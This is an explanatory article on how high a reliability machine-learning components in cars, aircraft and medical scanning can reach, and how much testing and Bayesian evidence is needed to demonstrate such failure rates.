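# Achieving very high reliability for machine-learning components in driving, aviation and medicine

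## What very high reliability means for a learned component

In machine learning, engineers collect examples instead of writing out a program's rules. The examples might be street photographs in which people have outlined every pedestrian. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the examples. A learned component is a part trained this way within a larger system. Driverless cars rely on learned components to find other road users in camera and radar data. Hospitals use them to read scans, and aircraft makers have tried using them to locate runways in camera images.

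In most uses of machine learning an occasional error does little harm, but in driving, aviation and medicine a single error can kill. People already do much of this work so well that fatal mistakes are rare. A component that is right 99% of the time may do well on a laboratory test, but if it makes ten decisions a second, it will make an error every ten seconds on average. Anyone who wants to use it needs to know how far the error rate can fall, what each further tenfold reduction would require, and what evidence would show that the reduction is real.

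### Failure rates and nines

A failure rate is the number of failures expected per unit of use, and it means little without a stated unit and kind of failure. Hours suit equipment that runs continuously, such as a flight control computer, and miles suit road vehicles. The demand is the natural unit for a component that has to respond on particular occasions. One demand might be a scan to read or a decision whether to brake. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment that contains electronics or software, makes a similar distinction. According to *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), the standard uses the probability of failure per hour for continuous functions and per demand for the rest.

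Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a component that is 99.9% correct has three nines. The last column below gives the average time between failures if the component faces one demand every second.

| Nines | Correct outputs | Failures per demand | Average wait for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 99% | 1 in 100 | under two minutes |
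| 3 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | just under three hours |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 in a million | eleven and a half days |
| 9 | 99.9999999% | 1 in a billion | 32 years |
| 12 | 99.9999999999% | 1 in a trillion | 32,000 years |

Percentages make these differences look trivial, which is one reason to use powers of ten instead (10^-7 means one in ten million). *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, classifies failure rates above 10^-3 per hour as low reliability, rates between 10^-3 and 10^-6 as moderate reliability, and rates below 10^-7 as "ultrareliability." "Ultra-high reliability" has the same meaning here.

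### Targets in aviation, industry and driving

Civil aviation uses a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The current American version is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft. It grades "failure conditions", which are harmful states of the aircraft that one or more faults can cause. A catastrophic condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its average probability must be on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. The limit is 10^-7 for hazardous conditions, 10^-5 for major ones, and 10^-3 for minor ones.

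The limit of 10^-9 per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition rather than to the whole aircraft. In the 1960s, the British authorities certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That left 10^-7 per flight hour for all system faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-9. The limit therefore rests on round estimates. The FAA warns that such values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10^-9 does not suffice if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

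IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. In Ladkin's summary, level 1 requires a failure probability below 10^-1 per demand, or below 10^-5 per hour for a continuous function. Each higher level lowers both limits tenfold, to 10^-4 per demand or 10^-8 per hour at level 4. These limits apply to complete safety functions, including their hardware, and concern random failures such as a part wearing out. The standard classes software failures as "systematic" and sets no numerical limit of this kind for software alone.

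Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called that distinction very misleading. A program that has failed on one input will generally fail on it again until someone removes the fault, so the failure is not random in that sense. But nobody knows when that input will next occur, so the user still faces some chance of failure in the next hour. The same argument applies to learned components, most of which also return the same output for the same input. Some projects do set numerical reliability requirements for systems that depend on software. Littlewood reports a requirement of 10^-3 failures per demand for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

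For driving, the usual benchmark is the failure rate of people doing the same task in matched conditions. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. The rate has since fallen to an estimated 1.02, about one death per 98 million miles, with 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026).

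Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 74 people per 100 million miles in 2024, but that count includes slight injuries. The driverless taxi company Waymo publishes a benchmark for serious injuries, which it derives from police records. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 0.21 crashes per million miles in which someone is seriously injured or killed, or about one every five million miles. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on city streets, excluding freeways, so it is not directly comparable to the national death rate.

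Within that average, Waymo gives 0.10 for Phoenix and 0.39 for San Francisco. By this measure, human driving is almost four times as dangerous in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Any failure rate, for a person or a machine, therefore needs a stated operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as road types, weather or patient groups. A benchmark also depends on whose driving it includes. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of the deaths in NHTSA's 2024 figures, and a benchmark of sober drivers would be harder to beat.

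### Sensitivity and specificity in medicine

Medicine has no equivalent of aviation's billion-flight-hour standard. The harm from a wrong reading depends on the disease, how soon someone would otherwise catch it, and what doctors do next. A test can also miss a disease that is present or flag one that is absent, and researchers report performance on each separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

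In a hypothetical screening programme, 50 of 10,000 people have cancer. A component with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 45 of the cancers, misses 5, and raises false alarms for 995 of the 9,950 healthy people. It misses 5 cancers per 10,000 scans, which sounds like better than three nines of reliability, but it misses one in ten of the people who have cancer. A component that labelled everyone healthy would be correct on 99.5% of scans and find no cancers. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the dangerous case is rare.

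The two measures also trade off against each other. Most such components produce a score, and someone chooses how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms in healthy people. Anyone claiming a number of nines in medicine therefore has to state whether it refers to missed disease or to false alarms.

### Converting one unit into another

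To compare a target per flight with a score per image, one needs the number of decisions. Butler and Finelli give the standard calculation. If a component has the same chance p of a wrong output on every input, and each input is an independent trial, then the chance of at least one wrong output in n inputs is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

which is very nearly n × p when p is tiny. Control software typically runs 10 to 100 times a second. At ten decisions a second, a ten-hour flight contains 10 × 3,600 × 10 = 360,000 decisions. If the chance of failure over the whole flight must stay below one in a billion, then p must stay below 10^-9 ÷ 360,000, or 2.78 × 10^-15 per decision. That is between fourteen and fifteen nines. The unit matters here: a limit of 10^-9 per flight *hour*, which is the aviation figure, works out at 2.78 × 10^-14, ten times looser.

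Ordinary American driving results in 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 3 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, just short of the ultra-high reliability range. At ten decisions a second, it is about 8.5 × 10^-12 deaths per decision.

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful when the inputs are camera frames. Successive frames are almost identical, so a component that misses a pedestrian in one is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next. This clustering does not make the target for p stricter, because n × p is an upper bound on the chance of at least one wrong output however the errors are distributed, and the true chance is lower when errors come in long runs. If a component were wrong either on every frame of a flight or on none, 10^-9 per decision would be enough. But comparing several frames to filter out stray errors does not help when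 all the frames are wrong together.

A chance of failure that varies with conditions is more troublesome. Suppose fog is present for 1% of driving time and makes errors a hundred times more likely. Fog then causes about half of all errors, and engineers who tested only in clear weather would measure about half the true rate. Butler and Finelli concede that a varying chance of failure would require even more testing than a constant one. Ladkin adds the condition that the output must depend only on the present input, not on anything the program has stored from earlier inputs, and grants that little safety software literally satisfies it. One remedy is to count a longer sequence of inputs as a single demand. Some reactor protection systems start each episode from the same state and reset themselves afterwards, so the whole episode counts as one demand. In a car, one encounter with a crossing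 pedestrian would be a more sensible demand than one frame.

A wrong output also does not always cause an accident. Butler and Finelli count any wrong output as a failure of the system, which is far too strict for a car's camera. Missing a pedestrian for a tenth of a second usually does no harm to the car's plan, and many of the pedestrians a component might miss are nowhere near the car's path. If only one wrong output in 10,000 led to an accident, the limit in the flight example would relax by the same factor, to 2.78 × 10^-11 per decision, but someone would have to show that the factor is right. Accidents can happen even when a tester would mark every output as correct, for instance when a detector places a cyclist within the permitted margin of error and the car passes too close.

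### How a learned component differs from ordinary software

Ordinary software, Butler and Finelli write, "is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification", but a learned component seldom has a full specification. Engineers can write down exactly how much brake pressure should follow from a given pedal position, but they use machine learning to detect pedestrians because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. This also complicates approval, because for complex systems the FAA expects developers to establish that the requirements are complete and correct and then to verify that the design meets them. A requirement for a learned component might be "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but the component contains perhaps millions of numerical weights, and no line of reasoning connects a particular weight to that requirement.

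Instead, the training examples specify most of what the component should do. If the training photographs include hardly any wheelchair users at night, the component may fail to detect them even though its code contains no mistake that a reviewer could find.

The inputs a component receives in use may also differ from the data used to train or test it. This is called distribution shift, and it can happen, for example, when a car is first driven in snow or a hospital installs a new scanner. Ordinary software suffers from it too, and Ladkin describes two cases. In the first, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into maintenance mode. If earlier users never entered that combination, a new user who does will see failures that the old record doesn't contain, even if all their other inputs match it. In the second, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on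 satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. Engineers can often trace such a dependence in ordinary software once they discover it. It can be harder to trace in a learned component, where it may be spread across the weights. A learned component will also often return a confident answer to an image unlike any in its training data.

Every copy of a learned component makes the same error on the same input, as with ordinary software. People and mechanical parts tend to fail individually, as when a tired driver misjudges a junction. If a new type of road sign confuses a driverless fleet, it confuses every car at once, though one repair can also reach them all.

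Littlewood points out that even in ordinary software a fix may introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm, and recommends the conservative course of treating the program after a fix as if it were new, counting only failure-free use since the last change. The case for restarting the count is stronger for learned components. A software fix sometimes changes only ten lines, but retraining usually changes all the weights at once, so a component that has improved on snow may have become worse on cyclists at dusk.

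### The component and the system, the fact and the proof

A neural network would have to reach 2.78 × 10^-15 by itself only if every wrong output led straight to disaster. A radar may detect a pedestrian whom the camera component missed, and a simple emergency brake may act when the main software does not. In aviation, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, so designers have to assume that any one part can fail, and they divide the failure allowance for the whole system among its parts. The risk also depends on how often a component is needed. A protection system that fails once in 1,000 demands and faces one demand a year leaves its plant unprotected about once in a thousand years. Even with a flawless detector, a car can crash if its brakes respond too late.

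Littlewood treats achieving a failure rate and demonstrating it as separate engineering tasks. A learned component might already have eight or nine nines of reliability without anyone being able to know. A failure chance of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures, or more than a million years of testing for a single unit. Evidence for such a low failure rate has to come at least partly from something other than running the component and waiting for it to fail.

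## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

The most direct evidence for a low failure rate is a long run without failures. A short calculation gives how long the run must be to support a claim, and as the claimed rate falls, the run soon becomes too long for anyone to carry out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component has passed N independent trials without a failure. If its chance of failing on each trial is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^N. Even a poor component can be lucky, so engineers look for the value of p at which luck becomes an implausible explanation. By convention, that is where the run would have had only a 5% chance:

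(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% confidence means that a component with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. A component that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good the components entering the test tend to be.

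Each additional nine of reliability requires ten times as much failure-free testing. The table applies the rule to failure rates per hour, for one copy of a system running day and night and for 1,000 copies running at once.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
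| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A component must be considerably better than the claim to have a good chance of passing such a test. One that fails at half the claimed rate would average 1.5 failures during the test and have only a 22% chance of passing. At a tenth of the claimed rate, the chance is 74%.

### Flight computers and test cars

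Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a later version of the paper quoted above, calculates how long it would take to test the flight computer in the earlier example, whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must stay below 10^-9. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten, which would take 114,000 years. A single failure is very weak evidence about a rate. A 95% claim by the rule of three would require testing for three times as long.

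Cars have a less demanding target, and a fleet can test on ordinary roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the latest estimated rate of 1.02, the distance rises to 294 million miles, because a lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate.

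That figure is a minimum because it applies only if no one dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for two aims that are more realistic, again with 95% confidence.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
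| Show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much larger because estimating a failure rate requires observing many failures. A count typically varies by about its square root, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)^2, or 96, deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 vehicles 400 years to drive.

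For the third row, testers also have to choose how much risk of missing a real improvement they will accept. If a fleet really was 20% safer, there would be a 50% chance of detecting the improvement after 5 billion miles. The 11 billion miles in the table raise that chance to 80%. Establishing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same 100-car fleet. Commercial fleets are now far larger, which shortens the time but doesn't reduce the miles required.

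Kalra and Paddock regard even these figures as optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the human fatality rate is fixed and exactly known. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also note that if policymakers accepted cars that were at most slightly worse than human drivers, fewer test miles would be needed to show that a car that was actually better met that standard.

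Claims about injury and crash rates need less test driving than claims about death rates, because injuries and crashes happen more often. By the rule of three, showing that a car does no worse than Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles takes about 14 million miles without such a crash. But a low injury rate does not necessarily mean a low death rate, because a car could avoid most low-speed collisions and still, on rare occasions, fail to see a pedestrian at high speed.

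### Fast tests of slow systems

Butler and Finelli were less pessimistic about systems that act rarely, because these need fewer trials to support the same failure rate per hour. Testing them can be practical if each trial is short. A system that must meet the flight computer's target but acts only once a day can fail about 2.4 times per billion uses. If each trial takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at that rate is 1.32 years. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence takes about four years on one computer, or two weeks on a hundred.

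Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help with aircraft. A flight computer has to act ten or more times a second, and testers cannot slow it down. Slower systems also tend to do more work at each step, so each trial takes longer. Someone also has to check whether every answer was right, which often takes much longer than producing it.

A component that reads medical scans comes closer to the exception. In use it may receive a scan only every few minutes, but it can process one very quickly, and hospitals keep archives of old scans to test it on. In the hypothetical screening programme above, 50 people in 10,000 have cancer. To claim with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cancers, its makers need to test it on 3,000 cancers without a miss, which requires about 600,000 scans. For 1 in 10,000 they need six million scans, which one computer could process in a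 week at a tenth of a second each.

The harder problem is knowing which of the six million scans show cancer. If each label is the opinion of the radiologist who first read the scan, a cancer that both the radiologist and the component missed counts as a correct answer. Later biopsies and follow-up appointments reveal some of these cases, but only for patients who return. Wrong labels can also count against the component. If 1 in 200 of the scans labelled as cancer shows none, a perfect component will appear to miss 1 in 200 cancers. Experts could re-examine every scan where the component and the label disagree, but this would not uncover the errors that the two share.

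The scans must also resemble those the component will receive in use, since the rule of three assumes testers draw their trials at random from real conditions. Suppose a new type of scanner will soon produce 1% of all scans, and the component misses every cancer on them. Its miss rate will then be at least 1 in 100, even if it made no mistakes on an archive of older scans. Developers who test many versions on the same archive and keep the one with the best score are also partly selecting for luck on those scans.

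### Where the limits lie

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued more generally that if regulators judge the other risks of an aircraft or a power station numerically, software makers should also have to demonstrate that their software meets a numerical requirement. They then examined the available evidence: failure-free testing, the trend in failures as developers repair faults, calculations about redundant parts, and good engineering practice. Each could support a reliability claim only up to some level. Combining them supported stronger claims, but still not strong enough for the most critical systems.

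They did not think the targets were absurd. A rate of 10^-9 per hour gives roughly a one in ten chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is not an excessive requirement for one of many critical systems on board. They concluded that nobody yet had a way to show that a system relying on complex software meets such a target.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looked back at the debate eighteen years later and found that the basic message still held. Some targets had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the corresponding requirement for Sizewell B. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers now had to ask whether the test equipment was faithful and whether the "oracle",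 the means of judging each answer right or wrong, could be trusted. The same two doubts apply to tests that use medical archives.

Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed limit on how reliable software can be shown to be. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting one, often at 10^-4 or 10^-5 failures per demand. The limit depends on the system, the evidence that engineers can collect about it, and the confidence they want, so it differs between a protection system of a few lines of code and an air traffic control network.

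They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence. Careful development, for instance, gives some reason to think that a program has no faults at all, but it does not show that the program fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The claim that a program has no faults can be useful if the program is short and simple, but nobody can seriously make that claim about a component that learned to recognise pedestrians from photographs.

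### Adding what engineers already believe

The rule of three does not account for what engineers know about a component before testing it, such as the findings of design reviews and simulations or the presence of an emergency stop. Bayesian inference is the standard way to include this knowledge. An assessor first assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is called the "prior". The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities with the test results, which gives the "posterior". Here 95% confidence does mean a 95% probability that the failure rate is low enough, given the prior.

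The prior is hard to choose. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends largely on the prior's exact shape, and no one can justify a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by asking assessors for only the beliefs they can defend, then finding the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driverless cars and extended it to records that include failures.

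In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets its engineering goal, a death rate of 1.09 × 10^-10 per mile, which is a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The assessor is also certain that the rate cannot be below 10^-15, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. The assessor does not specify how the 90% is spread over rates better than the goal, or where the remaining 10% lies.

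Infinitely many priors fit those two statements. Suppose the car has driven n miles without a death, and the assessor wants to claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The prior least favorable to this claim puts the 90% exactly at the goal, the highest death rate a good car can have, because that makes the clean record as unlikely as possible for a good car. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a good one.

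Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor's beliefs allow:

confidence = 0.9(1 − g)^n ÷ [0.9(1 − g)^n + 0.1(1 − h)^n]

where g is the goal and h is the human death rate per mile. The arithmetic is easier in odds. Before testing, the odds that the car is good are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the clean record has to multiply them by 2.11. Each mile without a death multiplies them by about e^(h − g), and the number of miles needed is therefore

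n = ln(2.11) ÷ (h − g) ≈ 69 million

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. But the method can also require more miles than RAND's, since an assessor who begins only 10% confident that the car meets the goal needs 476 million. However many miles the car drives, these beliefs never support a claim that it is better than the goal, because they don't distinguish a car that exactly meets the goal from one that beats it.

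A single death greatly increases the required distance. It rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million by the classical calculation, and from 69 million to about 1.56 billion by Zhao and colleagues' formula. The worst prior now has the 90% at the lowest permitted rate, 10^-15, instead of at the goal. At that rate a death would be extremely unlikely, so the death counts as strong evidence that the car belongs to the bad 10%. Much of the increase therefore comes from this lower limit, which the assessor may have chosen without much thought. With a limit of 10^-12, the total would be about 920 million miles.

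The example also shows how much the result depends on the prior. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, but only a 5% chance of passing the RAND test. Passing the shorter test is therefore weak evidence of safety, and an assessor who began with 95% confidence could skip it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to justify such strong priors for the safety levels that driverless cars need. Their best suggestion is a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

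Even then, the 90% should be the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini complained that hardly anyone collects such data, not even on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. The method is easier to justify for modest targets. With 90% prior confidence in a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, supporting a claim of one in 1,000 takes about 830 failure-free miles. The claim still depends on the assumed prior, but engineers can easily drive several thousand more miles to check it.

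### When the tests are not independent

Both calculations assume that the result of each mile is independent of the others, but failures often come in clusters. A stretch of fog can cause several mistakes in a row, and a program that has corrupted its own memory may keep failing until someone restarts it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds this possibility to conservative Bayesian inference. Its model includes the probability that a test fails and the probability that it fails if the previous test did. The assessor also states how likely it is that the results of successive tests are linked.

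In the first example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain the tests are independent, each success raises confidence in the claim. If there is some chance that failures cluster, confidence rises at first but starts to fall after enough successes. A very long run without failures could come from a reliable system or from an unreliable one that is between clusters of failures. Tests that are too easy, or an oracle that misses failures, would produce the same record.

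This is a worst-case result, and success does not always reduce confidence. But a count of successes cannot establish whether the testing was good, so testers have to investigate that separately, for example by varying the conditions or by planting known failures to see whether the oracle detects them. Isolated failures among many successes are evidence that the tests can provoke failures and that failures do not all occur together. In some of Salako and Zhao's cases, confidence can then keep growing where a record without failures would eventually reduce it.

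The decline does not occur if the system might have no faults at all. If an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system is perfect and sees a 10% chance that its failures cluster, the assessor's confidence would rise and level off at 87.5%. Salako and Zhao do not extend this exception to driverless cars, because they do not expect the cars' learned components to be free of faults.

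### New versions and new cities

A long failure-free record applies only to the software version and conditions it was collected in, and developers keep changing both. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who has 69 million fatality-free miles on an old version and some confidence that the new one is no worse. If the assessor is certain of this, all the old miles count and the new version needs no driving. At 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

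The last figure looks paradoxical, because the old version needed only 69 million miles in total, but the assessor starts with different beliefs about the two versions. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal, but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse than the old. That leaves a 20% chance that the new version is worse by an unknown amount, and more miles on the old version can't reduce that chance. Beyond a certain point, they even increase the distance the new version must drive, because the more flawless the old version looks, the more plausible it becomes that it was exceptionally good and that its successor is not. An assessor with direct evidence about the new version might do better to start again.

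It is unclear whether anyone can justify the 99% figure for a learned component. Retraining changes most of the weights, so comparing a new version with the previous one has to rely on tests, which are poor at revealing rare failures. If a fleet drives ten million miles a month and receives a retrained component every two months, no version will accumulate more than 20 million miles.

The same mathematics applies when a fleet moves to another city, with the old city in place of the old version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a smaller case, in which a car moves to an area where 9% of scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that the move does no harm. With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new area alone, confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area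 raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off, so further driving in the new area would then add more confidence than further evidence from the old one.

### Staged deployment

No company can drive hundreds of millions of miles before carrying its first paying passenger, so companies start with a few cars and add more as their safety record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give a mathematical basis for this practice. They ask how likely an accident is during the next limited period of operation, which is much easier to answer than whether the car will meet its target over its lifetime. If that risk is acceptably low, the fleet operates for the period, and if no accidents occur, the result justifies a longer period or a larger fleet.

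A clean record alone does not justify expanding a system's use very much. If an assessor has no prior knowledge of the failure rate and considers every rate equally likely, then after n miles without an accident, the chance of another m miles without one is about n ÷ (n + m). After a million accident-free miles, the chance of another 100,000 without an accident is 91%, but the chance of another million is only 50%.

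Prior knowledge again makes a large difference. The assessor may be 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Before any driving, the worst case is a 10% chance that the car is certain to kill someone within its first million miles, so the risk over that distance could be as high as 10%. After ten million miles without a death, the highest risk consistent with the same prior beliefs is below 0.4% for the next million miles, compared with about 1% for human drivers.

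The weak point is the 10% risk at the beginning, which the public bears before there is enough of a record to assess it. If the prior confidence was misplaced, the first evidence may be a death. The first stage therefore needs other evidence, or safety drivers ready to take over. A major software update raises the problem again, because the old version's record may not apply to the new one.

### Logs that omit the type of failure

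The calculations so far count failures without distinguishing their types. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when the log doesn't record the type. Its example is a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). As long as the monitor has never failed, a log that omits failure types is as good as one that records them.

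One failure can make the two analyses give different results. Suppose the assessor is sure that even a good monitor sometimes fails, but does not know how often it makes each type of error. Good monitors might then fail only by missing hazards and never give false alarms. In that case, a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not a good one. The lowest defensible confidence falls to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation can raise it. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred cannot draw that conclusion, so the analysis with less information gives a more favourable result, even though it also assumes the worst prior.

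If earlier evidence shows that good monitors make both types of error at least occasionally, an assessor can regain confidence after a failure, but only slowly. In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of error into account then needs roughly ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. When a log doesn't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

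A log that recorded the type of each failure would avoid the problem, but the type is not always easy to establish. When a monitor intervenes and the car brakes safely, nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. Engineers have to reconstruct that from the recorded sensor data, often by simulating how other road users would have reacted, and the failure type they assign is then only as trustworthy as the simulation.

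## How reliability improves with data, computing power and repair

Developers lower a machine-learning component's failure rate by correcting the failures they find, collecting more training data, and using more computing power to train larger models. All three bring quick gains at first and slower ones later, so the cost of a very reliable component depends mostly on how fast the gains shrink.

### Rules of thumb for the cost of a nine

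Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and in his view "every single nine is the same amount of work." That would explain why self-driving cars that seemed nearly finished took so long. Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He roughly estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years. At that pace, five more would take 8 to 13 years.

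The writer Kevin Kelly repeats this equal-effort rule in The Technium's *The March of Nines*. He also reports a harsher rule from some technologists, that each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the last. Each nine would then cost about nine times as much as all the earlier ones together. Kelly puts Waymo's spending so far at about $25 billion, and guesses that another $25 billion and at least another decade would let one person look after 100,000 cars. That guess fits the equal-effort rule if Waymo still needs about as many nines as it has already gained. Under the tenfold rule, the next nine alone would cost about $225 billion.

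Neither rule is backed by measurements. Karpathy did not say whether the nines counted drives, miles or decisions, and Kelly attributes the equal-effort rule to "workplace folklore". But the two rules imply very different curves. If every nine takes equal effort, the failure rate falls exponentially as effort accumulates. If every nine takes ten times as much effort as the one before, total effort grows about tenfold per nine, so the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to total effort.

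### Finding and repairing faults

Butler and Finelli cite figures from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan measured how often six ordinary software programs failed as they removed one bug after another. The results for one program were as follows.

| Bugs removed | Share of inputs on which the program failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.077% |

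Five repairs took the program from failing on almost every input to failing on fewer than one in a thousand. To predict the effect of further repairs, engineers use a reliability growth model, a formula fitted to a record like this one. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates, which implies that each repair divides the failure rate by about four. Each additional nine of reliability therefore takes between one and two repairs, however many nines the program already has. The flight computer described earlier may fail on no more than 2.78 × 10^-15 of its inputs. By this model, the program would meet that limit after 23 repairs, only 17 more than it has had.

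Engineers have to find a bug before they can repair it. In the fitted model, the 23rd bug causes a failure about once in 10^14 inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, testers would need an average of 340,000 years to find it. The other five programs would need between 9 and 58 repairs under the model, and finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testing would also be slow for a program that handled one input a minute and had to fail less than once in a billion hours. The last bug would take 19 to 66 years to appear, even if testers could run the program a thousand times faster than in real use.

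Both rules of thumb therefore describe the same program. Each nine needs the same number of repairs as the last, as in Karpathy's rule, but ten times as much testing to find the bugs. Early in a project, failures are plentiful and progress is limited by engineers' time, so it is reasonable to describe each nine as taking equal effort. Later, engineers spend most of their time waiting for failures. A growing company can delay this slowdown for a while. A fleet that expands tenfold every two years collects ten times as much experience in each period, so it could keep gaining nines at a steady pace, but the pace drops once the fleet stops growing.

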